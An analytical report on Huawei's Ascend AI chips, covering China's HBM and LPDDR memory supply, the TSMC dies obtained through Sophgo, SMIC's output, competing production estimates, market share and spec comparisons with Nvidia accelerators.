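The estimate for 2026 depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats the 30,000 wafers as the rate CXMT reaches in December, not the average for the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an Ascend. Wafers that CXMT starts after July therefore become 2027 chips. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If CXMT expanded early in the year, Huawei could have had memory for several hundred thousand more chips. Reuters' report makes early expansion less likely, since CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E in October.

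Epoch AI thinks that by 2028 Chinese HBM alone could support Ascend production of about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. It expects Huawei to be making the Ascend 960 by then, which counts as roughly one H100 and has 288 GB of memory, so this would take nearly 300 million GB. The 240,000 chips in the 2026 estimate need 23 million GB. Supply would have to grow more than tenfold in two years, through higher yields as well as more wafers.

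CXMT could ramp up HBM production faster if it gave HBM a higher priority. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafer capacity. CXMT would have to produce less ordinary DRAM and convert those lines to HBM, and well-designed sanctions could slow the conversion considerably.

Even in Epoch AI's forecast, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's chips in 2026 also provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Combining many weaker chips adds to Huawei's memory needs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system has 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but less than twice its computing power. Each CloudMatrix uses 3,072 of the stockpiled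 HBM stacks.

### Two memories for the Ascend 950

Huawei responded to the shortage by designing one compute die for two kinds of memory. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, called both proprietary HBM. The 950PR's 1.6 TB/s memory is HiBL 1.0, which Xu described as cheaper than HBM3E. The 950DT's 4 TB/s memory is HiZQ 2.0.

Epoch AI doubts that HiBL is HBM in the usual sense and thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper, low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops. Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips but plenty of LPDDR. A purported photograph of the 950PR also shows what appear to be memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have designed a custom memory that follows neither standard.

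SemiAnalysis describes the memory as HBM. Shan and Patel listed the memory of the 950PR they tested as HBM, and Huawei's monitoring software displayed it under the heading "HBM-Usage". They also found different stack heights among versions of the 950, which would also fit HBM, but they did not specify which versions were 950PRs.

The software label is weak evidence, because it may be Huawei's standard name for the main memory of any Ascend. The amount of memory required is stronger evidence. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 950PRs in 2026, about half of all its Ascends that year. At 128 GB each, they need 96 million gigabytes, four times the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's estimate for the 950DT. If HiBL were ordinary HBM, either Chinese factories would be making several times more of it than analysts think, or Huawei would have a large, unidentified foreign source. HiBL is therefore more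 likely to be LPDDR or a custom design that is easier to make than HBM. A published teardown could settle the question.

A card built on the 950PR provides another clue to the memory's structure. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists the card with 112 GB of HiBL, and TrendForce reports a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s. Both figures are seven-eighths of those for the full 950PR, which would fit a design with eight memory units of 16 GB and 200 GB/s each, one of which Huawei leaves out or switches off on this card. Each unit would have half the bandwidth of one of the 910C's HBM2E stacks. This design would let Huawei sell packages with a faulty unit.

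### What the slower memory is good for

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that LPDDR and similar memory would not suit leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei avoided part of this problem by aiming the 950PR at prefill and recommendation systems.

Prefill can run on slower memory because the chip can use each weight it reads for many tokens. At 1 PFLOPS in FP8, the 950PR can perform 625 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and the 950DT can perform 250. Each FP8 weight takes up one byte and is used in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The 950PR must therefore apply each weight to about 310 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the 950DT must apply each to 125.

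During prefill, a prompt of several thousand tokens easily meets that requirement. During decode, each user normally adds only one token at a time, so a 950PR would need more than 300 users at once, and reading their KV caches would slow it further. Many current models make this harder because they send each token through only some of their weights, so each weight is used for fewer tokens. A data centre can instead run prefill on 950PRs and pass the KV caches to 950DTs for decode.

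The 950DT has reached customers roughly when Huawei planned. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) said that Huawei Cloud would open its Ascend 950 service in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. According to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), the first 950DT cluster, which serves foreign customers and cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), started operating in mid-November. At the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, that sum would buy at most 7,500 chips, so the cluster does not show that Huawei has enough HBM to make the chip in large volumes.

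Huawei's next chip will need more and faster memory. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will have 288 GB of memory with 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth and will launch in the first quarter of 2027. If it uses eight stacks, each must deliver 1.2 TB/s, the full speed of HBM3E, which CXMT's samples reportedly did not reach. The memory in 240,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs would be enough for only 80,000 960DTs.

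## How many Ascend chips have been made, and from whose dies

Huawei probably shipped 700,000 to 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and the main outside estimates for 2026 are about 1.5 million. SMIC did not make all the compute dies in them. By late 2024, TSMC had made two to three million dies for a Chinese intermediary, and Huawei built many of its 910Bs and 910Cs with them. Sales of these two chips are therefore weak evidence of what SMIC can manufacture.

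### The dies from TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a 910B and found a compute die made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described this as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips itself. The die matched one that TSMC was producing for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

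Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to this design and that most had probably reached Huawei. His estimate appears in Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters report. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's total at more than 2.9 million, but government officials told CSIS it was more than 2 million. The figures may differ because the higher one includes faulty dies. If 70% of 2.9 million worked, Huawei received about 2 million working dies, enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses.

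US rules already required a licence before TSMC could make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused Sophgo's order because the design was plainly meant for AI and the dies could easily end up with a company like Huawei. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips at 7 nm or better that could run AI. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List.

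The department also issued the Foundry Rule that month, which moved advanced chipmaking to a system of approved customers. CSIS expects this to keep Chinese AI companies from using TSMC, even through shell companies. It sees two remaining risks: an approved chip designer might secretly pass dies to Huawei, or Huawei might order through shell companies from another foundry, such as Samsung or Intel. If the rules work, Chinese designers can have their AI chips made only in China, as CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out.

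TSMC's penalty is less clear. Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that it could be $1 billion or more, because the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. That fits SemiAnalysis' estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. The government had taken no public action at that point, and TSMC said it was cooperating. Notebookcheck later wrote that TSMC had been fined $1 billion, but it may have misread the Reuters report.

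### What the 910C teardown found

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. The results became public in October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made the compute dies in multiple samples. The samples also contained parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, and used an older generation of HBM.

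In a statement that Notebookcheck quotes, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology". This suggests that Huawei was using up a stockpile and had not found a new way to buy from TSMC.

The House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the teardown in a letter to the commerce secretary. It argued that the available evidence pointed to a chip made in Taiwan and South Korea, and that China might be unable to produce the 910C at scale "or even at all". The samples don't support so broad a conclusion, because SMIC was also making Ascend dies and a few samples can't show how many 910Cs contained SMIC's. But the committee is right that the 910C doesn't prove SMIC's ability. For example, a benchmark run on a 910C with TSMC dies measures Huawei's design on TSMC's process.

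SMIC took over from TSMC gradually. It was making dies for the 910B while TSMC was still supplying Sophgo, though Patel and colleagues say SMIC struggled at first. They say the stockpile of TSMC dies sustained Huawei through 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected it to run out by about June 2026.

The Ascend 950 is a better test of SMIC because its compute die is a new, smaller design, so Huawei cannot build the chip from the Sophgo dies. Unless Huawei has found another foreign source, every 950 depends on Chinese manufacturing.

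### The published estimates

The lowest estimate comes from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for 2025 would be "at or below 200,000" Ascends. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him directly, and Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also covered the hearing. Kessler warned that the US should not take comfort in the figure, because China was "catching up quickly".

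By December, officials in the same administration were using a far higher number. In deciding to allow H200 sales, they considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that the House Select Committee on China quotes.

Bloomberg reported Huawei's plans in September 2025, citing people familiar with them, and Gulf News carried the story as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Shipment counts come from the market research firm IDC, whose figures for the first half of 2026 appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Epoch AI cites the Wall Street Journal's figure.

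| Period | Estimate by | Published | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 507,000 | Chips shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | US Commerce Department | June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity, in chips |
| 2025 | Mizuho | 2025 | Over 700,000 | Ascend 910-series chips |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Chips, including 653,000 910Cs |
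| 2025 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies, including inventory |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | Chips produced |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via Gulf News | September 2025 | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, including those for 600,000 910Cs |
| 2026 | US officials, via House Select Committee on China | December 2025 | "A few million" | Production capacity for the 910C |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips Huawei expects to ship |
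| 2026 | Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Chips produced, median estimate |
| January–June 2025 | IDC, via TechNode | October 2026 | Over 300,000 | Chips shipped in China |
| January–June 2026 | IDC, via TechNode | October 2026 | 572,000 | Chips shipped in China |

### Why the figures for 2025 differ

Converting dies into chips removes some of the disagreement. Bloomberg's sources put 910C production in 2025 at roughly 300,000. At two dies each, those chips need 600,000 dies, which leaves up to 400,000 of the million for 910Bs, which use one die each. The total is at most 700,000 chips, close to Mizuho's figure and about 13% below Patel and colleagues' figure.

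The two sources disagree more about the mix of chips than about the total. Patel and colleagues count 653,000 910Cs, more than twice as many as Bloomberg. Their 805,000 chips contain about 1.46 million dies, while Bloomberg's contain at most a million, so the estimates differ much more in computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips adds little independent support, because its model relies on SemiAnalysis' figures for Huawei's memory supply.

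Kessler's 200,000 is almost certainly too low as a count of all Ascends, since IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first half of the year. Patel and colleagues also rejected the number as very inaccurate. Kessler may have meant only 910Cs. Huawei had told customers that year that it could sell them 200,000, with another 100,000 reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

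Alternatively, the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made from new SMIC dies and left out the TSMC stockpile. At a die yield of 20%, a wafer supplies enough dies for about six finished 910Cs, so 200,000 chips would take about 33,000 wafers. That is 2,800 a month, or 14% of the 20,000 7 nm wafers that CSIS believed SMIC was making each month. That share would be plausible because SMIC also had to supply Huawei's phones.

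### Why the figures for 2026 differ

Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies for 2026 would go into 700,000 planned chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. The new chip appears to be the 950DT, which has only two compute dies according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg's sources may have also counted two smaller input/output dies, which seem to be visible in a purported photograph of the closely related 950PR.

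Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, more than twice as many as this plan. Epoch AI's total includes 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 950PR, which was not one of the two types of chip in the plan that Bloomberg saw.

The 950PR also undercut a forecast by Patel and colleagues. They wrote in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, and that output would probably fall. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first six months of 2026, well above its shipments in the same period of 2025. They had dismissed the kind of slower memory that Huawei used in the 950PR.

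Their analysis suggests where the American officials' "few million" may have come from. They calculated that SMIC could make enough dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited, but that Chinese HBM would support only about 300,000. A few million is a reasonable estimate of how many chips SMIC's dies could supply, but far too high for finished 910Cs. The number helped to justify H200 sales, so the distinction mattered for policy.

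To ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, Huawei would need to deliver about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. The 950DT is arriving late in the year, so some of those chips may not reach customers until 2027. At the first-half rate, Huawei would ship about 1.1 million for the year.

### Produced, shipped and installed

Dies can sit in inventory for months until memory and packaging are available. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough dies for 1.175 million Ascend chips in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000. Bloomberg's totals include dies in inventory and depend on Huawei's internal yield estimates, so they are closer to a production plan than a count of finished chips.

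Rotating chairman Xu Zhijun said on 17 September 2026 that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 systems, each with 384 Ascend 910C chips, according to the interview transcript in 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). These systems contain at least 384,000 chips. If Bloomberg's figure of about 300,000 910Cs for 2025 is right, they would have used all of that year's production and some of the next year's. By Patel and colleagues' figure, they would have used less than 60% of the 910Cs made in 2025.

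There is no public count of the Ascend chips installed and running. Chips can sit in storage while a customer builds a data centre or adapts its software, and Huawei also needs some as spares. The number in use is therefore lower than cumulative shipments, by an unknown amount.

The same transcript mentions a cluster of 256,000 cards that was being deployed and tested in September. If it used one 950DT per card, it would need 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026. Xu said large-scale supply of 950DT systems would not begin until the end of 2026 or early 2027, so the cluster was probably far from complete.

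### How many of the dies SMIC must have made

Ascend shipments through 2025 could have come almost entirely from TSMC's dies. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the Ascends of 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million compute dies. Industry sources told CSIS that a quarter of 910C packages failed. If the same share failed across all these Ascends, Huawei used about 2.7 million dies to make them, and TSMC had made more than 2.9 million.

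That explanation can't account for the total in the first half of 2026, when IDC counted 572,000 Ascends. If they all had two dies and packaging losses stayed the same, Huawei needed another 1.5 million dies, bringing the total since the start of 2024 to 4.2 million. SMIC must have supplied at least 1.3 million of those, or 2.2 million if TSMC supplied only 2 million. Bloomberg's lower count for 2025 would reduce the minimum from SMIC to about 600,000.

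These calculations combine sources that may count differently, and they omit the 910Bs Huawei sold in 2023. Still, they suggest that SMIC has made hundreds of thousands of Ascend dies, and probably a million or more. At a 40% yield on the 910C's large die, 1.3 million dies would take about 41,000 wafers, or two months of SMIC's capacity at CSIS's figure of 20,000 wafers a month. SMIC can evidently make these chips in volume, but Huawei's shipments so far have not required a large part of its capacity over two and a half years.

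### Buyers and market share

Alibaba and Tencent are among Huawei's major customers, according to Gulf News, and as of September 2025 they used its best chips mostly to run already-trained models. Huawei's cloud unit is another large user. The 100,000 910Cs reserved for it and possibly for state projects made up a third of the chips Bloomberg expected that year.

Some buyers also compete with Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the Chinese market for data-centre accelerators in the first half of 2026, and Baidu's Kunlunxin had 4%. Cambricon, which gained customers while Ascends were in short supply, had 5%, or roughly 100,000 chips. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments.

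Nvidia was still ahead with 678,000 chips and a 34% share, while Huawei had 28%. Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% from about 1.2 million a year earlier. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as telling the Associated Press that the company had held about 95% of the market before the export controls.

Xu said in the September interview that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no number or period. He acknowledged that data on Nvidia's sales were hard to collect and said he relied on Huawei's own data. His claim conflicts with IDC's count for the first half of 2026. He could still be right about the following months, or about revenue or computing power, since a chip count weights weak and strong Nvidia cards equally.

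IDC does not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few can have been licensed H200s, because those first entered the mainland in August. The 678,000 may be mostly weaker cards that need no licence and chips that arrived through unofficial channels.

Nvidia's lead is much larger among chips already in China. It sold an estimated one million H20s there in 2024 and shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025. Huawei shipped a little over 800,000 Ascends over the same 18 months, if Patel and colleagues' figure for 2024 and IDC's for 2025 are comparable. Even if Huawei now sells more chips each month than Nvidia, it would need a long time to pass Nvidia's installed total.

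### More demand than supply

Huawei says production limits its sales. When asked how Huawei would encourage Chinese AI companies to train models on Ascends, Xu said the question was how many chips it could supply. He said not very many 950PRs were available. He expected global supply and demand for AI hardware to balance around 2029, and perhaps later in mainland China.

Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told the same reporters that six or seven Chinese laboratories would try to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and that this required clusters of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 cards. Six clusters of 256,000 would need about 1.5 million Ascends, as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Liao was promoting a product of that size, and not every laboratory will be able to pay for one. But Huawei also has to supply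 customers who only want to run models.

The House Select Committee on China cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity and putting Huawei's orders first. CSIS's industry sources said that even without such an order, Huawei could limit how much capacity its Chinese rivals received because of its size as a customer and its standing with the government.

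### Sales abroad

Huawei exports very few Ascends. Kessler told Congress in 2025 that most or all of that year's chips would go to companies in China. In September 2026 Xu said Huawei had no plans for a full international expansion because it could not meet demand at home. It was running tests in several countries and supplying a limited number of chips there to customers who could not get an alternative or wanted a second supplier.

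Such sales can be uncertain, as in Malaysia. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Malaysian government had quickly distanced itself from a proposed Ascend project because of American export controls. In 2026, a reporter asked Xu about reports that Malaysia was again considering the 910C, this time for a national AI programme. Xu did not confirm a sale and said that Chinese customers with urgent needs came first.

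The clearest sale to foreign users so far is the 950DT cluster that started operating in mid-November 2026. Its price would buy at most 7,500 Ascends, about 0.5% of the output Epoch AI expects for the year. Huawei Cloud also plans to offer an Ascend 950 service abroad, which would let foreign customers rent the chips.

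## How one Ascend compares with one Nvidia chip

The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's strongest accelerator, performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, but has about 20% more memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth and nearly seven times its peak speed on 4-bit numbers.

The table lists peak arithmetic rates in teraFLOPS (TFLOPS). "None" means the chip has no hardware for that number format, and a dash marks a missing figure. The rates exclude the speedup from sparsity, a shortcut for models in which half the weights are zero.

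| Chip | First shipped | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | About 400 | None | None | 64 | About 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | About 800 | None | None | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | Under 600 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4.0 | – |
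| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | None | None | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 148 | 296 | None | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,100–1,400 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Late 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | – |

The rates for the 950s come from Huawei's white paper, which Lockwood summarises. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's rate and bandwidth. The 910B's are half of those because it has one die instead of two. The power limit for the 950PR is that of the Atlas 350, a card with a slightly weaker version of the chip. Epoch AI gives the H100's arithmetic rates, the B300's FP4 rate and Rubin's bandwidth. The other Nvidia figures are the company's published specifications.

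Huawei's rates for the 950 are slightly too high for this comparison because they include both the chip's cube cores, which do matrix arithmetic, and its vector cores, which do more general work. Nvidia counts only its matrix units. The cube cores run FP8 at twice their FP16 speed, so their FP16 speed is the difference between Huawei's FP8 and FP16 rates, 1,034 − 547 = 487 TFLOPS. The vector cores add the other 60 TFLOPS to each rate. In matrix arithmetic alone, the 950DT has 49% of the H100's speed in both formats.

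Huawei also sells weaker versions of the 950DT. The white paper lists the chip with 36, 32 or 28 working cube cores, and the table shows the 36-core version. Huawei's product page for the Atlas 650E, a server with eight 950DTs, gives totals of 12.48 PFLOPS in FP4 and 768 GB of memory. That is 1.56 PFLOPS and 96 GB per chip, which matches the 28-core version. Each chip in this server has 22% less FP4 throughput and a third less memory than the one in the table.

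### What the 910C loses without FP8

The 910C does not natively support FP8, the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek and other labs train and release large models. An H100 is about 1.2 times as fast as a 910C when both use FP16. Switching to FP8 doubles the H100's speed but not the 910C's, making the H100 about 2.5 times as fast.

Longer numbers also take more memory. In an example TrendForce cites, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB in FP16. In FP8 it needs 70 GB and fits on one H100, while the FP16 version needs two 910Cs. If each 910C holds half the FP16 model, it reads its 70 GB in about 22 milliseconds, and the H100 reads the whole FP8 model in about 21. It therefore takes two 910Cs to generate text as fast as one H100, even though the chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth.

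Engineers can avoid part of this loss by storing the weights in 8 bits and expanding them to 16 just before the calculation, which saves memory but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The 910C can also calculate faster with 8-bit integers (INT8). But integers are evenly spaced, whereas FP8 values lie closer together near zero, so a model converted from FP8 to INT8 can lose accuracy and needs testing.

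The 950 fixes the problem by supporting standard FP8, as well as MXFP8 and MXFP4, in which small groups of numbers share a scaling factor. It also supports HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format, which Xu described as nearly as precise as FP16. But for a model that has to run in FP16, the 950DT is about 30% slower than the 910C.

### Where the gap comes from

The H100 and the 950 have almost the same area of compute silicon. The H100 has one die of 814 mm², and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Huawei has also moved the I/O circuits to two separate dies, which should leave more room for arithmetic on the compute dies.

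Transistor density explains only a small part of the difference. TSMC's 5 nm process, which is closely related to the one Nvidia uses for the H100, is about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3. The H100 is twice as fast as the Ascend, so density leaves a factor of about 1.7 unexplained.

The H100's lead over the Ascend 950 in FP16 throughput seems to come more from its larger number of arithmetic units than from its faster clock. Each cube core in the first Ascend performed 4,096 FP16 multiply-adds per clock cycle. If the 950's cube cores do the same, its 36 cores perform about 147,000 per cycle and would need a clock of 1.65 GHz to reach 487 TFLOPS. The H100 performs about 270,000 per cycle at about 1.83 GHz, so it would have 1.8 times as many units running 1.1 times as fast.

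Huawei used some of the 950's die area for a larger shared cache, 128 MB compared with 50 MB on the H100, which reduces how often the chip has to read its slower main memory. Epoch AI notes that Huawei also used die area to support SIMT, the programming model behind Nvidia's CUDA, and that this makes the 950 easier to program than earlier Ascends.

Older chips suggest that Huawei's designers can achieve high compute density when they choose to. The 910C delivers about 0.6 TFLOPS of FP16 per square millimetre, compared with 0.38 for Nvidia's A100, which is also a 7 nm-class chip.

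Power may limit the clock speed. At 600 W, the Atlas 350 would deliver about 1.3 TFLOPS of FP8 per watt, less than half the H100's 2.8. If Huawei raised the clock, the chip would need more power and a higher voltage, and its efficiency would fall further.

The B300's much larger lead in FP4 is the product of several factors. Its two dies are near the maximum printable size, so it has about twice the 950's silicon area, and its process is about 1.2 times as dense. Nvidia also gave the B300 extra FP4 hardware, so it runs FP4 three times as fast as FP8, compared with twice as fast on the 950, which adds another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these explain a factor of about 3.7 in the 6.75-fold lead. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from clock speed, power and design, and is close to the 1.7 that separates the H100 from the 950.

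### Tests and claims

Few public measurements show how close Ascend chips come to their peak rates. The best-known result for the 910C is from DeepSeek, whose research suggested that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to a report that Lockwood cites. The figure has circulated without details of the model, number format or number of simultaneous users.

Without those details, the 60% is hard to interpret. The 910C has 96% of the H100's memory bandwidth and 81% of its FP16 rate, but only 40% of its FP8 rate. If both chips ran FP16, the 910C used its hardware less efficiently than the H100, probably in part because of software. If the H100 ran FP8 in a test limited by arithmetic, 60% would be a surprisingly good result. The 910C tested may also have contained TSMC dies.

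Huawei claimed that the Atlas 350 has 2.87 times the performance of an H20. Tom's Hardware wrote that nobody could verify this, because the H20 does not support FP4, the format in which Huawei had advertised the card. But dividing the two chips' FP16 rates, 425 by 148 TFLOPS, gives 2.87, so Huawei's number is probably a ratio of specifications rather than a test result. It also favours the Ascend because it leaves out memory bandwidth, which is 4 TB/s on the H20 and 1.4 TB/s on the Atlas 350. Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so the H20 should be nearly three times as fast at decode.

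The 950PR that Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis tested in October 2026 had 28 cube cores and 128 GB of memory. It matches neither of the two versions in Huawei's white paper, which pairs 28 cube cores with 112 GB. With no program running, the chip drew 203 W, about a third of the Atlas 350's power limit.

Some of the tests used pointer chasing, in which each memory read supplies the address of the next one. The chip can't start a read early, so the test measures delay. Reads took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of a small test running at once and 182 with 56 copies. With 64 copies the time jumped to 391 nanoseconds, which suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores and that the last eight copies waited for a second round. This fits Huawei's description of two vector cores for every cube core.

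A longer test compared how quickly each core read the same addresses. The cores fell into two groups that matched the two compute dies. Software can treat the 950PR as one processor, but the read delay depends on which die a core is on. These tests support Huawei's account of the chip's layout, but they do not measure how fast the chip runs a language model.

### Price and the choice of measure

The next table compares the B300 with the best version of the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000, though it found no authoritative price for the 950DT.

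| Measure | B300 | 950DT | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 13.5 | 2.0 | 6.75 times |
| FP8 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 4.5 | 1.03 | 4.4 times |
| FP16 arithmetic (PFLOPS) | 2.25 | 0.55 | 4.1 times |
| Memory (GB) | 288 | 144 | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| FP4 arithmetic per dollar (TFLOPS) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |

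The last two rows depend on the assumed price. If the 950DT cost $20,000 before Huawei's recent 60% price rise, it now costs $32,000. At that price, the B300 provides 5.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Huawei would have to charge about $5,900 for the 950DT to match the B300 on FP4 arithmetic per dollar.

Companies in China cannot legally import the B300, so the H200 is a more realistic alternative. An H200 cost about $110,000 at October's unofficial server price. Per dollar, a 950DT offers nearly twice as much FP8 arithmetic and nearly three times as much memory bandwidth, even at $32,000. The true advantage is smaller because the H200 price includes the rest of the server, but the weaker Ascend chip can still be the better buy at Chinese prices.

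The older 910C is still good value for models that run in FP16. At Morgan Stanley's figure of about $15,000, it provides about twice as much FP16 arithmetic per dollar as a $20,000 950DT.

Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell a closer match for the 950PR than the B300 is. Both the RTX Pro 6000 and the 950PR have about 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and both suit prefill.

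### The 960 and 970 against Rubin

Huawei has brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960. In April 2026, slides from Huawei (2026) still listed it for the fourth quarter of 2027. In September, rotating chairman David Wang announced two versions, the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR for the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of the original plan and the 960PR one quarter ahead, as 杨 (2026) reported in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*.

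The 960DT's arithmetic rates in the table are from 李 (2026), *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. The 970's rates are from Huawei's 2025 roadmap, and its memory figures are from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. The figures for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's successor, are Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Chip | Expected | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
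| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | – | 38 | 256 | 31 |

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Its calculations use the older schedule, so the new dates might shorten the lag.

The 960DT will match the H100 in FP8 about four and a half years after the H100 first shipped. Under the original schedule, the lag would have been more than five years. Even the shorter FP8 lag is longer than Epoch AI's range.

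Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to the FP4 performance of Nvidia's B200, which launched in late 2024. If the 970 arrives at the end of 2028, as Huawei planned in 2025, the lag will be four years. Wang has since said only that it will launch in 2028. A launch early that year, a year after the 960DT, would reduce the lag to a little over three years.

The lag in memory is much shorter. The 960DT should match the B300's capacity and exceed its bandwidth about a year and a half after the B300 came out, if Huawei can get memory fast enough. The 960DT might also have more memory than Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB for that chip because memory is scarce, after planning about 1 TB.

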